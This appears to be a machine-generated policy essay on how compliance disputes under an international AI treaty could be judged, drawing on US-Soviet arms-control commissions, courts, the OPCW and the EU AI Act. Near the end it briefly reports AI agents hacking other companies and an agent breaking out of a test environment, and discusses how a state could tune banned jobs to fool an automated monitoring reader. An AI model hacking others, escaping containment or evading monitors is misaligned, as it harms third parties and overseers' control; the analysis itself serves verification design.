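### Can a two-member council be repaired?

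Barring the accused from voting doesn't work on a council with two members, because the accuser would then judge its own case. The council would need other members.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council with 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority of the council can approve an inspection, and no member has a veto. A Conference of all the parties considers compliance cases that the council refers to it.

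Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because the United States and China lead in AI, no agreement could work without them, and fewer members can change the rules faster. Both governments would probably also resist letting states with no leading AI companies vote on who may search their companies. If so, the realistic choice may be between a council that cannot condemn its members and no agreement.

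New START let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without evidence of wrongdoing or the other's consent to a particular visit. Similarly, the United States and China could each be allowed to make, say, ten of the year's 20 inspections without a vote. Those visits would require no proof, and the cap on their number, rather than the strength of the suspicion, would limit the nuisance. The council would still have to agree on a verdict, but the inspectors would at least have seen the site.

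### What two-party commissions have settled

American and Soviet negotiators began setting up commissions of this kind in the 1970s, and none had a judge. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each side decided for itself whether the other was complying. The two sides used the commissions to exchange technical information and work out compromises.

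They sometimes succeeded. In the dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, both sides at least agreed on what they were arguing about. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Three members of the US Congress visited in 1987 and doubted the claim, and Soviet representatives on the commission had to concede that the radar would track space objects poorly. American officials reportedly warned that the Senate might reject the next treaty, START, if the radar stayed. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

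START's commission had a stranger success. The treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24, although the two were essentially identical. Because the treaty required visible differences between types, the commission agreed that Russia would mark the new launcher and attach a red-painted box to the missile's container. The United States never treated the missile as a compliance concern, though according to Podvig and Woolf, the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed.

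A council of the United States and China could settle an AI case in the same way. If both governments wanted to train somewhat larger models, each might overlook the other's breaches, however good the evidence was. This might preserve the agreement, but it would be bad for other countries if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. Governments outside the council could use their own intelligence to object, but they would have no vote.

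The commission of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty failed to resolve the dispute over the 9M729 missile, which the United States accused Russia of testing illegally. Either party could call a meeting to "resolve questions relating to compliance" (Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*), but the commission had not met since 2003 when Washington requested a meeting in 2016, two years after making its accusation public. The two sides met in Geneva that November (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). They met again in December 2017 without a breakthrough (Carnegie Endowment, 2018).

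Podvig and Woolf give several reasons for the failure. The United States did not share its evidence that one missile had flown in both sets of tests, so the sides never agreed on the basic facts. Washington seems to have wanted an admission before it would discuss a remedy. By the end, neither government was much inclined to defend the treaty.

*The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (Stefanovich, 2020) gives a view closer to Russia's. Russia had complained about American target missiles since 1999 and about armed drones since the early 2000s. In Russia's view, the commission stopped meeting because the United States would not discuss these complaints. Stefanovich adds that the United States tested a cruise missile from a launcher of the disputed type almost as soon as the treaty ended, which supported Russia's claim that such launchers could fire cruise missiles. When each party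 accuses the other and there is no outside judge, neither has much reason to concede first.

New START had a stricter rule, under which its commission had to meet within 45 days of the requested date. The two sides arranged a meeting in Cairo for late November 2022 to discuss resuming inspections. The day before, Russia postponed it by a decision "at the political level", then refused to reschedule because of American support for Ukraine (Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*). The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia had still not met its duty to convene the commission by the end of 2024. A missed meeting is about the easiest breach to prove, yet only the two parties could rule on it. The treaty's term ended on 5 February 2026, a date the Arms Control Association (2023) had cited three years earlier when urging both sides to return to talks.

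Signed logs would remove one cause of these failures, because two governments that held the same hashes could not easily dispute what the log contained. The governments would still have to attend the meeting and agree on what the jobs were for.

A government that expects nothing from the formal procedure may bypass it. After somebody poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal with a nerve agent in England in 2018, Britain questioned Russia through diplomatic channels without invoking the consultation article of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia complained about this, and the OPCW's members never ruled on the case. Britain and its allies instead each applied their own standard of proof and, as Chalmers and Wingo recount, expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions.

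### Courts and arbitrators

A court would at least give reasons for its verdict and face pressure to name its standard of proof, but getting a case to court is difficult. The test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, allows members to refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The draft agreement's articles on disputes contain no route to a court.

How much proof the accuser needed would depend largely on what it chose to allege. If it accused the state of seeking superintelligence, the judges would probably treat this as one of the gravest charges and require fully conclusive evidence, which the chatbot company's log does not provide. If it alleged only that 2% of the chip-hours were missing from the log, a lower standard would be enough, and readings from accurate meters might meet it.

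Courts are also slow. The judgment against Myanmar came nine years after the events. Arbitrators can work faster. In the Moscow laboratory case, they ruled about two years after the tampering, using a standard of proof already set by the anti-doping rules. An AI agreement could use arbitration for record-keeping breaches, with a standard set in advance and a list of arbitrators whom both sides had cleared to see secret material. A training run could still finish in less than two years, so inspectors would need the power to seal a cluster while the case continued.

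### Should experts find the facts and governments give the verdict?

The OPCW and the IAEA mostly divide the work in this way, which helps their staff stay neutral. The test-ban treaty goes further. Its technical staff distribute the monitoring data, and the member states decide what a suspicious event was. Some negotiators wanted independent experts to assess an accuser's evidence before the council voted on an inspection, but the treaty does not include that step.

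The objection to this division is that experts choose thresholds too, and those choices can decide a case even though they may look technical. The OPCW's investigators themselves adopted the reasonable grounds standard, and nuclear safeguards planners accept a 5% false alarm rate.

In the chatbot company's log, for example, 96% of the 601 jobs that both experts condemned were banned. If the staff had instead reported every job that at least one expert condemned, the list would have had about 1,840 jobs, and only 47% would have been banned. Both lists come from the same experts reading the same log, but a government shown the short list would see a strong case, while one shown the long list would see more offences and weaker proof.

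Dividing the work still seems better than letting one body do it all, provided that the staff reveal their choices. They could publish both lists with the error rates they measured on planted jobs, and leave the governments to choose and state a threshold. The members who condemned Syria never stated one. The negotiators could also settle the most important numbers, such as the acceptable rate of false alarms, before any state is accused and its allies want to change them.

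The draft agreement's Technical Body would have trouble staying independent. The council appoints the body's Director-General and can dismiss them, and each council member can veto the body's decisions. The draft does not specify whether a factual report counts as a decision. If reports do count, an accused power on the council could block the factual findings as well as the verdict.

### An AI system as first reader

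If a log held a million jobs, an automated reader would in effect make the first decision in the dispute. The IAEA already uses AI for a simpler version of this task. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a system that gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and adds an AI-generated prediction of how relevant each item is to safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. People could not check every job in the chatbot company's log this way. They would read about 1% of the jobs, and the automated reader's decision to pass the other 99% would be final unless a random check caught a mistake.

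The accused government would need to know that the log reader was not leaking its companies' secrets or inventing suspicions, and the accuser would need to know that the reader was not overlooking evidence. Other governments might have to vote on the reader's results without being able to test it.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of the code and confirm that it transmits only what it should, whereas nobody can control what an inspector remembers. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute by running jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration relied on a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data secret while processing it. Harack thinks it is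 good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. He would use a neutral data centre for state secrets.

Examining code helps less if the reader is an AI model. Both sides could check which model ran and that only its flags left the building. But they could not tell from its billions of numerical weights how it would judge an altered optimizer, so they would have to rely on planted test jobs. Harack points out that a developer who knows the tests in detail can prepare for them. An accused state with its own copy of the reader could likewise rewrite its banned jobs until the reader passed them.

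One solution would be for each side to supply a reader, and for human experts to check any job that either reader flagged. If both had the invented reader's error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 99% of the banned jobs instead of 90%, but the experts would have to check about 20,900 jobs instead of 10,900. Requiring both readers to flag a job would leave far fewer to check, but the accused could then train its own reader to pass everything, which would restore the veto. If one flag were enough, the accuser could submit too many false flags for the experts to check, so each side would need a limit on how many jobs it could flag.

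### What a regulator can already do

The European Commission has more power over AI companies today than any international body. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information is an offence in itself, so the Commission does not have to prove what a company was hiding.

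The first test may come soon. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations as early as December.

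The Act does not state how sure the Commission must be. EU judges, who can review its fines, would probably borrow from competition law, where the Commission has to prove the infringement and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. An accused company would have a real appeal, which a state does not have when the IAEA's Board finds that it cannot rule out diversion.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The answer may depend largely on whether an agent that breaks out of a test environment still counts as only being tested. The exemption would be a much larger obstacle to policing a ban on AI research, since most of the banned work would take place before any model went on sale, and the EU would have to change the law before it could police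 such a ban.

A regulator also judges companies, not governments. Article IX of the draft agreement requires every party to have a domestic agency that penalises forbidden research, but rivals would give little weight to an agency's assurance that a company from its own country was innocent. They would have good reason to believe a finding of guilt, which would probably settle what the company had done and leave the council to decide whether the government had permitted it.
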